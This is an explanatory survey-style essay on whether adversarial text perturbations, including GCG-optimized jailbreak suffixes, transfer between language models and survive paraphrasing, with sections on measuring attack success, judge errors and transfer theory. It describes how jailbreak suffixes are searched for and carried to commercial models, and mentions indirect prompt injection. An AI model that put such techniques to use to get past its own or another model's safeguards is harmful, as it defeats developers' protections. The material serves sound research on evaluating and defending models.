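# Do Adversarial Text Perturbations Survive Paraphrasing and a Change of Model?

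## What an adversarial text perturbation is and how its robustness is measured

An adversarial text perturbation is a change to the words or characters of an input, chosen to make a language model give a wrong or forbidden answer. Examples include misspelling a word to get spam past a filter and adding a line of gibberish to a question to get a chatbot to answer something it would normally refuse. These perturbations are part of adversarial machine learning, which is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defenses against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004.

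Much of the early work on neural networks dealt with images, where an attacker can change the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice. In their survey of early text attacks, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out that words and characters are discrete, so they can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Readers notice edits, and a spell-checker may undo them. A small edit can also change the meaning. If deleting "not" reverses the verdict of a film review, a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. For classifiers, a perturbation therefore counts as adversarial only if the right answer stays the same while the model's answer becomes wrong.

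Attacks on chat models usually aim for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The text doesn't have to look normal to a human reader, so the attacker can alter it as heavily as they like, provided the request remains intelligible. In a related attack, indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks, such as sorting mail) reads while working.

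Attackers usually find a perturbation using one model and one exact wording. Whether it still works when either changes depends a good deal on the kind of perturbation.

### Tokens and the kinds of perturbation

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which has a number in a fixed list. A common word such as "house" is often one token, while "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". If someone types "unbeliev4ble", the tokenizer uses smaller and rarer pieces. A person can still read the word easily, but the model receives a different sequence of numbers. Developers also build different tokenizers, so two models can receive the same string as different sequences. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) wanted to search for a single string against several chat models at once,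 but they could not combine Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama 2 models because the two families do not share a tokenizer.

A perturbation is token-level if its effect depends on the exact tokens. It is meaning-level if its effect comes from what the text says, so a paraphrase can have the same effect. Most real perturbations fall between the two.

Character edits are close to the token-level end. Changing "The film was terrible" to "The film was terrib1e" may prevent a sentiment classifier from recognizing the word that carries the sentiment. The effect depends on how the tokenizer handles the digit, and correcting the spelling removes it.

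An adversarial perturbation can also be a synonym swap. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot was dull" as negative but "The plot was uneventful" as positive. The meaning has hardly changed, so a reader would give both sentences the same label. The effect depends on the specific word "uneventful". Swapping in "boring" would probably not have changed the label, and a paraphraser might well replace "uneventful" with "boring".

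An appended trigger is a fixed phrase that an attacker attaches to many different inputs. For example, adding "as my dentist remarked" to any review might push a classifier toward "positive". An experimenter can test whether a similar phrase, such as "as my doctor mentioned", has the same effect. If it does, the classifier is responding to something in the phrase's meaning. If only the original phrase works, the effect is token-level.

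An optimized suffix is a trigger picked by a search program, and papers often call it a "trigger" too. It is usually a mix of word fragments, punctuation and pieces of computer code. The string has almost no meaning, so there is no equivalent sentence, which puts optimized suffixes at the far token-level end.

Rewritten requests are at the opposite end. For example, a library's chatbot might be instructed never to reveal how a novel ends. It declines when a user asks for the ending, but it may well comply when a user claims to be a translator and asks it to check a summary of the last chapter against the book. Dozens of wordings of this request would work equally well, because its success depends on the pretext.

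### How a search finds an optimized suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method used in most studies of optimized suffixes. GCG has four main parts.

The search begins with a target reply, an opening in which the model agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is how the novel ends". The target does not contain any particular forbidden content. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun by agreeing.

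Next comes a loss, a single number for how far the current suffix is from producing that opening. For a request *r*, a suffix *s* and a target opening *y*,

$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid r, s)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the whole opening, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The likelier the opening, the lower the loss.

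The search then has to improve the suffix, which is hard because text is discrete and trying every possible token in every position would take far too long. But the model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the search can use these to compute a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if one token were replaced with another. The estimate is rough but good enough to produce a shortlist of promising swaps.

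Finally, the program runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps and makes the greedy choice, keeping whichever swap gives the lowest loss. The cycle then repeats from the new suffix. Gradient-guided swaps existed before 2023. An earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues describes HotFlip, which used gradients to choose which single characters to change.

GCG is a white-box attack because computing its gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. An attacker who can only send queries to a model, or who has no access to it at all, is limited to black-box attacks and cannot run GCG on it. GCG's loss covers only the opening words of the reply, so a suffix can score very well in the search and still produce a reply that starts with "Sure" and then turns into nonsense.

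### Changing the model, changing the wording

To test a change of model, researchers take perturbations designed against one model, the source, and try them unaltered on another, the target. A perturbation that also succeeds on the target is said to transfer. Transfer lets attackers target a model without access to its weights, because they can run the search on a model that anyone can download and then try the result on a commercial one. Zou and colleagues reported that this worked on several commercial chatbots, but Meade and colleagues disputed how general the effect is. For developers, transfer affects how much protection secret weights give and whether a good result for one model is evidence about the next.

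To test whether a perturbation survives paraphrasing, researchers keep the target model the same and pass the perturbed input through a paraphraser, often another language model prompted to restate the text. They then check whether the attack still works on the target. If perturbations rarely survive, developers have a defense that is easy to run and requires no knowledge of the attack. Rewording also matters to attackers when nobody is defending, because an agent may summarize a web page before acting on it and so receive any hidden instruction in the summary's words.

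In a paraphrasing test, an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, because the paraphraser may soften the request, garble it or decline to restate it. A careful experiment therefore includes a check that the paraphrase preserves the original request.

An adversarial perturbation can fail under paraphrasing and on a second model for different reasons. Paraphrasing replaces the exact tokens, more or less by design. A second model with the same tokenizer receives the same tokens that worked before but may respond to them differently. A perturbation could therefore transfer well to another model but fail after paraphrasing, or the reverse. It is reasonable to guess that token-level perturbations fail both tests and meaning-level ones pass both, but that guess doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

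### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which the attack works, but published rates often differ in what they count.

Attack success rates can be misleading because some inputs succeed without any perturbation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a widely used comparison of jailbreaks built on 160 supposedly harmful requests. With no jailbreak, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model. Many of the requests were not harmful (one was for tips on using adult dating apps), so much of an attack's score on them would not be due to the attack. The excess success rate corrects for this by subtracting the success rate for the same inputs without the perturbation from the attack success rate. Meade and colleagues report their results this way but set negative values to zero, which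 hides cases where a suffix makes a model refuse more often than before.

The transfer rate also depends on which inputs are counted in the denominator. In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, 60 perturbations succeed on the source model, and 18 of those 60 also succeed on the target. If the other 40 fail on the target, the transfer rate is 18% over all inputs and 30% over the inputs that succeeded on the source. The 30% is the conditional rate, which matters to an attacker who tests every perturbation on the source and sends only those that worked there. The 18% describes the whole procedure, including the perturbations that failed on the source. A weak attack can have a high conditional rate. If only 10 of the 100 perturbations succeed on the source, and 5 of those 10 are the only ones that succeed on the target, the conditional rate is 50% but the overall rate is 5%.

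Now suppose the researcher also sends the 100 original requests to the target with no perturbation, and 10 of them get an answer, all from among the 18. The perturbation is then responsible for 8 successes. The excess success rate is 8 points over all inputs, or about 13 points over the 60 that worked on the source, which is less than half of the 30% calculated without this comparison. Subtraction gives only a net figure, so a perturbation that gained answers to 12 requests and lost answers to 4 others would also come out at 8.

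An attack's success rate can also vary greatly with the number of tries and how they are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists several definitions of success rate in current use: the average over repeated attempts, success on any of N attempts, and success with any of several variants of the attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 for this example because it occurs in a published comparison, where one attack had 392 sampled replies per request to choose from and a reported success rate of 89%, while GCG had one reply and a rate of 31%. When they sent the 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and counted a request as a success if any try worked, the rate was 83%. A transfer rate that takes the best of many suffixes should therefore be compared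 with a baseline that gets as many tries.

### Who decides that an attack worked

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes a correct label to an incorrect one. A chat model replies in prose, so a person or program, called the judge, must decide whether the reply counts as compliance.

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is string matching. Zou and colleagues searched the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted a success if none appeared. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists all the phrases. This method counts gibberish as a success if it contains none of them, and counts a complete answer as a refusal if it contains the word "illegal", which is also on the list.

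The alternative to string matching is to have a second language model read the reply and rate it. The two methods give very different success rates. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same GCG attacks both ways in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. On a very small Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% by string matching and 62.6% with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On a small Llama model, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

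Model judges mostly match human labels better than string matching does. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had three experts label 300 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 90.3% of the time. String matching agreed 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the harmless replies as successful attacks. A third of the exchanges came from harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and string matching does badly on these because it counts any ordinary answer as a success. But *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used only replies to harmful requests and still found that a keyword judge was wrong on 53.2% of the harmless replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found a rate of 23% on another sample. Because the error depends on the replies, there is no fixed correction for string matching.

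A judge can also undercount jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text, missed 60.9% of the responses that Chao and colleagues labeled as jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues counted jailbreaks with string matching, while Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, so some of the difference between their conflicting results on transfer may come from the judges.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust model judges in general. *GuidedBench* (2025) compared three judges with two human experts on 700 randomly chosen replies and found agreement between 88.5% and 97.1%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that judges performed near chance. Differences in the samples explain part of the gap. The second study labeled only replies that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, and people confirmed only 1,437 of them, about 22%. Other judges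 then had to separate the correct flags from the false ones, with the easy refusals already removed. A judge can therefore be right about most replies but wrong about most of those it flags, which inflates an attack's success rate because that rate counts flagged replies. The inflation is worst for attacks that sample thousands of replies and stop at the first flag.

For transfer the awkward case is a judge whose accuracy differs from one target model to another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini as judge agreed with people on 91% of the replies from one model and on 13% of those from another, DeepSeek-7B, where all its errors were missed successes. A perturbation carried over to DeepSeek-7B would have looked like a failure whatever it did. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR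 the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% only because the judge's mistakes are more often misses on the first system and more often false alarms on the second.

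By the same formula, if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the perturbation, subtracting the baseline leaves an excess success rate equal to the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The false alarms cancel, so the excess has the right sign but is too small. They don't cancel when the perturbation changes the kind of reply the judge reads. Optimized suffixes may well do that, because a nonsensical string in the input can produce confused or invented text in the output, and judges raise false alarms on confused text.

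## Theory of why a perturbation might work on a second model

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers and built most of the theory for images. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that most work still dealt with image classification. Researchers have proposed three overlapping explanations for transfer. Two models may react alike to the same small changes, share whole regions of inputs that fool them, or have learned the same fragile patterns from their training data.

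### Early reports from image models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it, then showed the altered images to other networks. Their transfer tests used MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits. In one test they split the 60,000 training pictures in half, trained networks on each half, and tested each network on images altered to fool networks trained on the other half. The error rate was 5% to 8%, against 2% to 3% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. The two groups of networks had no training pictures in common, so the weakness could not be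 specific to one training set.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the transfer of perturbations between models to networks being too linear. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of *n* pixels by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Hundreds of changes, each too small to see, can therefore have a large combined effect. Many perturbations work as long as their direction roughly matches that of the weights, and networks trained for the same task may all come to resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving simpler models digits that had fooled a deep network. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it gave the same wrong answer as the deep network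 84.6% of the time. For a less linear kind of model, the figure was 54.3%.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested other kinds of model and found that transfer was common but very uneven. A decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the perturbed digits, depending on which model the perturbations were designed against, while a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. Differences in perturbation size may explain some of this variation, because the perturbations designed against the decision tree were about a tenth as large as the others.

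### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a perturbation designed on one model should affect another. Their loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, so the attacker wants to raise it. (GCG's loss is one the attacker wants to lower, but the argument is the same with the sign reversed.) Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the target's loss at the input *x*, which for an image has one entry per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation δ,

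$$\ell_t(x+\delta) \approx \ell_t(x) + \delta\cdot g_t$$

The attacker doesn't know *g*ₜ but does have the source model's gradient, *g*ₛ. The step of length ε that raises the source's loss fastest is δ = ε*g*ₛ/‖*g*ₛ‖. Putting that into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta\ell_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

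where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With ε = 0.5, ‖*g*ₜ‖ = 4 and cos θ = 0.2, the target's loss rises by 0.4. An attack on the target itself has cos θ = 1 and raises it by 2.0. If the target gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by 1.0, the direct attack works and the transferred one doesn't. A transferred step of 1.25 would be enough, if the approximation still holds over that distance. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations.

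A cosine of 0.2 is small but well above chance. In a picture of 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given gradient and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so noise does little. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives a simple example of how two models' gradients become aligned. Two logistic regressions, trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s, learn similar weights. The gradient of a logistic regression points along its weights, so the two gradients also line up.

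Demontis and colleagues also looked at model complexity, meaning how flexibly a model can fit its training data. Complex models tend to have larger gradients, which makes them easier targets. They also make poor sources, because their loss has many local peaks and a search can stop at one that no other model has. The researchers trained a simpler and a more complex version of several types of classifier on pictures of 8s and 9s. Within each type, the simpler version was harder to fool directly, and its perturbations transferred better on average. When the cosine between two models' gradients was higher, the transferred attack also tended to come closer to the direct one.

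A transferred attack sometimes beats a direct one, although the formula implies that it never can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Direct attacks then caused errors on 17.9% of inputs, while attacks transferred from an ordinary network caused errors on 19.6%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother source model can lead the search to a better perturbation than the target's own gradient would. The formula covers only one small step, so I expect it to be least reliable for long searches.

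### Shared adversarial subspaces

The gradient is the most effective direction for a perturbation, but others may work too. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more with the gradient. For α = 0.2, that allows 25 directions, each with a fifth of the gradient's effect. Weaker directions can fool a more vulnerable model, so more directions work against it.

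For one pair of networks trained on MNIST, researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per picture that fooled the source model, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations drawn from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Adversarial inputs therefore fill a broad region, much of which the two models share. The overlap was smaller for two convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The researchers found 15 directions for this pair, and about 2 transferred, but random perturbations from the space still fooled the target 63% of the time.

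Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must be shifted before each model's answer changes. In the direction of the attack, the source model's answer changed at an average distance of 1.64, and the target model's changed within about 0.32 of that point. Their perturbations had a length of 5, more than enough to change both answers. A perturbation only just long enough to change the source model's answer might not change the target's.

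They also showed that two accurate models can both be easy to fool without sharing the same weaknesses. A linear and a quadratic model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, initially shared more than 60% of their adversarial examples. The researchers then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and classify every image correctly. Both models were still easy to fool, the quadratic one by changing whether the two signs matched, but neither model's perturbation worked on the other.

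### Shared fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the common weaknesses to the data. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change from an allowed set Δ(*x*):

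$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps a model predict the label, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use the texture along with the ears and tail. Another model trained on similar photographs will probably learn to use it too, so a perturbation that alters the texture can cause both models to misclassify the image.

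To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now took for a cat was labeled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabeled. A new model trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. A little of that accuracy could have come from visible features that the perturbations had also shifted. In a stricter version, each class was always given the same wrong label, so visible features pointed to the wrong answer, and the model still scored 43.7%.

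To test transfer, they trained five network designs on the stricter set. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. Shared features would produce this pattern, though five designs is a small sample. Tramèr and colleagues had found something similar without using a source model. They shifted each image of a 3 toward the average 7 and each image of a 7 toward the average 3. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a deep network's from 99.3% to 43%, but a convolutional network's only to 76%.

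Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one model but don't transfer to others. A new model trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation.

### Where the argument weakens for text

Demontis and colleagues assume that the source and target read the same input features, such as the same pixels. This assumption fails for language models because each learns its own table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. One table may use 2,048 numbers per token and another 4,096. Even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one table has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. The angle between the two models' gradients is therefore meaningless.

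Models with the same tokenizer do at least have the same possible token swaps. If an attacker replaces token *a* with token *b*, the estimated change in a model's loss is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

where *e* stands for that model's embeddings and *g* for its gradient at that position. Each model gives one estimate per swap, so it is possible to compare the two lists of estimates in place of the two gradients. Suppose three swaps would lower the source's loss by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the target's by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A search on the source picks the first swap and gains only 0.1 on the target, although another would have gained 0.6. Picking the best of thousands of candidates, over and over, favors swaps that exploit the source's peculiarities.

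Swapping a token also moves the input a fixed distance, often too far for a linear estimate to be accurate, so GCG has to check its shortlisted swaps by running the model.

If the tokenizers differ, the models don't share the same set of possible token swaps. Changing one token in the source model's input may change three in the target model's input and alter how the neighboring characters are split. The attack might still transfer, since both models receive the same characters, but the first-order argument gives no reason to expect it.

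Discrete inputs alone don't rule out transfer. Demontis and colleagues repeated their tests on Android malware, representing each app with 5,000 yes-or-no features and letting the attacker add up to 30. The main results held. But the source and target models used the same 5,000 features, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer between models with different tokenizers.

Counting perpendicular directions is also hard when inputs are discrete. For discrete malware data, Tramèr and colleagues instead sorted the most influential features into separate groups and changed one group at a time. For text, a researcher could count separate edits that fool both models, but could not sample a continuous space between them.

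The idea of fragile features applies to text more easily, because the allowed changes can be word swaps or added punctuation. If positive film reviews in a training set happen to contain more semicolons than negative ones, a classifier may learn to count semicolons, and an attacker can exploit this by adding semicolons to a negative review. It is harder to say what feature of the training data a meaningless suffix would exploit in a chat model.

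Transfer may also depend on what the attacker wants the second model to do. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an image study by Liu and colleagues in which perturbations meant to cause any wrong answer transferred easily, while those meant to cause a particular wrong answer rarely produced that answer on a second model. GCG aims for a particular opening to the response, which resembles the harder case. But if a chat model mainly either complies or refuses, there is only one wrong answer to aim for.

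### What each explanation predicts

None of the three explanations was designed for paraphrasing or chat models, but each has consequences for them.

| Explanation | Similar models | Exchanging source and target | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | More transfer if the same edits move both models' losses | Transfer is easier from a smooth source and to a target with large gradients | Most of the effect disappears unless the new words happen to push the loss the same way |
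| Shared subspaces | More transfer if many different edits fool both | Transfer is easier from a model with few adversarial directions to one with many | Small rewordings often work, because the region is broad |
| Shared fragile features | More transfer if the training data are alike, even between different designs | Transfer is easier from a model that uses many fragile features to one that uses some of them | The effect lasts only if the paraphrase keeps the feature |

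A perturbation can transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other, because its gain depends on the size of the target's gradient as well as the cosine between the two gradients. If two models have gradients of size 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.2, a step of 0.5 along the second model's gradient gains 0.4 on the first, while a step of the same size along the first model's gradient gains 0.1 on the second. Transfer can also be uneven when models share adversarial subspaces. If one model has 40 adversarial directions, another has 30, and they share 24, then 60% of the first model's directions transfer to the second, and 80% of the second's transfer to the first. A thought experiment by Tramèr and colleagues leads to a similar prediction for features. If two models each use a different half of the features, a perturbation designed against one shouldn't fool the other, but one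 designed against a model that uses all the features should fool both.

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a large asymmetry in transfer between two linear classifiers, one of which was smoother because they had trained it with a stronger penalty on large weights. Perturbations designed against the smoother classifier gave the other an error rate of 87.1%. Perturbations designed against the other gave the smoother one an error rate of only 11.7%, barely above its 10% without them. Gradient alignment predicts an asymmetry in this direction, although the perturbations that transferred well were also larger. Transfer between chat models can be asymmetric too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that suffixes transferred better from a Llama 3.2 model to a Qwen model than the other way.

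Rewording can be treated as a change of model. Lin and colleagues (2019), as described by Gu and colleagues, put a transformation in front of an image classifier and counted the combination as a new model if the loss stayed about the same. Similarly, a paraphraser followed by a chat model would count as a new model if the answers to ordinary requests stayed about the same. But Lin and colleagues' transformation divides every pixel value by the same number, which weakens a perturbation while keeping its pattern, whereas a paraphraser can remove the pattern altogether. For example, the semicolon trick might work on every classifier trained on those film reviews but fail if a paraphraser changed the punctuation.

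## Experiments on text classifiers

A text classifier gives each input one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Transfer is easier to study in classifiers than in chat models because researchers can train dozens of them with little compute, change one design choice at a time, and count successful attacks without a judge to grade the outputs.

### Synonym swaps across 63 models

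Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested how well synonym swaps transfer among 63 classifiers. Sixty of these combined ten networks with six kinds of input. The networks had one to six layers and were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time; bidirectional LSTMs, which read it in both directions; or convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect patterns in short runs of tokens. Four kinds of input used whole words, with embeddings that were initially random or came from one of three published collections (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). The fifth used single characters, and the sixth used both words and characters. The last three classifiers were BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, larger networks that read pieces of words and had learned from a large amount of text before being trained to classify.

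The researchers used two attacks and two datasets, AG News (news articles labeled by topic) and a set of film reviews. Both attacks replace words with synonyms of the same part of speech from WordNet, a database of English words. One attack, PWWS, is greedy and makes the most damaging swaps first. The other is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most damaging ones. For each source model, the researchers attacked 1,000 texts and tested the other models on 500 altered texts that had fooled the source. The transfer rates therefore cover only texts that had already fooled the source model.

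Raw rates can mislead because some models are easy to fool with almost anything. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model twice from different random starting weights and measured how often perturbations designed against one copy fooled the other. They called this the target's base rate and subtracted it from the rates for other sources. Suppose 70% of the perturbations designed against model C fool model A, and 50% fool model B. If A's base rate is 90% and B's is 60%, the perturbations fall 20 points short on A and only 10 points short on B. (This is a different correction from the excess success rate.)

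They then changed one factor at a time. For example, to test the effect of architecture when the target was a two-layer word-level LSTM, they used a two-layer word-level CNN as the source. The table gives the average distance from the base rate, so a larger number means the factor mattered more.

| Factor that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, genetic |
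|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embedding | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps are much smaller under the genetic attack, ranging from 3.0 points down to 1.3 on AG News. Distances from a base rate don't show whether the genetic attack transferred well everywhere or badly everywhere. It was the stronger attack when aimed directly at a model, so it may have changed texts enough to fool most targets, much as larger perturbations did in the early image experiments.

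The differences in tokenization tested here are mostly between word-level and character-level models. On AG News, perturbations made with the PWWS attack against word-level models with randomly initialized embeddings fooled other models of that kind 45.7% of the time and character-level models 21.4% of the time. Two modern chat models differ much less in tokenization, since both split text into pieces of words.

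A result in the study's appendix suggests a reason for the large effect. The researchers took a headline beginning with "Storage" and measured how much each of eight synonyms for that word lowered each model's confidence in the right label. In many word-level models, five of the eight synonyms had exactly the same effect within each model. This would happen if the five were missing from the model's vocabulary, because a word-level model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token.Swapping in any of the five would then amount to deleting "Storage", both for that model and for any other with a similar vocabulary. A character-level model could still use the synonym's spelling.

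### Tokenizers and character edits

Synonym swaps leave spelling intact, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an attacker's misspellings. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) studied this with random errors instead of attacks in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. They tested nine embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists, and scored them on how well they matched people's ratings of similarity. All nine models kept 87% to 89% of their original score when 10% of the words were deleted, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced.

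The difference comes largely from the tokenizer, because a misspelling changes how a word is split, while a deletion leaves the other tokens unchanged. At a 10% error rate, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

To measure how much the nine models disagreed, Tao and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the models' scores by the mean. This spread was 14.2% for character errors and 2.2% for deleted words. Among models that shared a tokenizer, the spread for character errors fell to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Models with the same tokenizer are often related in other ways too, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the tokenizer matters. The researchers also tested all nine models with the same number of character errors grouped into longer runs, which damages fewer words. The spread fell from 14.3% for single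 characters to 5.6% for runs of twelve.

They also used the same recipe to train a character-level model and three models that read pieces of words. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of language models with different tokenizers, similarly found that a model reading raw bytes lost very little to spelling errors in English. Reading text this way is less efficient because the same text takes many more tokens.

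Large language models may be less sensitive to this. Tao and colleagues measured how much the next-token prediction changed in 18 of them, and found a spread of 4.8% for character errors and 2.0% for deleted words. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that language models still perform well on ordinary text split in unusual ways, such as "cat" split into "c" and "at". So an unfamiliar split isn't enough to disrupt a model if the characters are correct.

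None of these experiments tested whether an edit designed against one model also works on another. Two models can lose the same share of their accuracy on different inputs. The nine embedding models differed by only 3.3% in how much they lost to random synonym swaps, but when Yuan and colleagues chose synonyms to fool a particular model, tokenization had the largest effect on transfer. Character edits should, if anything, transfer less well between models with different tokenizers, because even the average damage they do depends on the tokenizer.

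### Why transfer to BERT is harder than transfer from it

The AG News results under PWWS were also far from symmetric. Each figure in the table is the share of perturbations designed against the row's model that fooled the column's model. "BERT" stands for all three models in that family.

| Source | BERT | CNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 39.6% | 34.8% | 35.7% | 34.6% |
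| CNN | 16.9% | 44.2% | 34.3% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 19.0% | 35.3% | 44.8% | 39.4% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 18.3% | 33.7% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Perturbations designed against one LSTM fooled another 44.8% of the time but fooled BERT models only 19.0% of the time. Perturbations designed against BERT models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. They fooled BERT models 39.6% of the time, so the 19.0% rate isn't only because BERT models are hard to fool. Using perturbations designed against the other family instead of the same one lowered the success rate by about 9 points on LSTMs and 21 points on BERT models.

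Yuan and colleagues think the reason is that BERT models rely on more of the words. They replaced each word of the "Storage" headline with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much each model's confidence fell. Most models depended mainly on the same three words, while the BERT models relied on a wider set. A swap that removes an LSTM's main keyword leaves BERT with plenty of other words to use. An attack on BERT has to change more of the text, so it will probably change the LSTM's keywords too. This resembles the thought experiment by Tramèr and colleagues about models that use all or half of the features. The explanation is plausible, but Yuan and colleagues illustrate it with only one headline.

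Even if it is right, it doesn't show that BERT's architecture is responsible. The BERT models also had far more pretraining than the LSTMs and CNNs and used a different tokenizer, and the study did not separate these factors by training a BERT from scratch on whole words. Pretrained embeddings alone made little difference. Averaged over all sources, perturbations fooled word-level models 41.5% of the time with random starting embeddings, 41.3% with word2vec and 38.4% with GloVe, compared with 21.0% for the BERT family. The gap could therefore come from the pretraining of the whole network, the tokenizer or the architecture. The rates also include texts that the target would have misclassified without any swap, which inflates the figures for less accurate targets.

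### Ensembles and word-replacement rules

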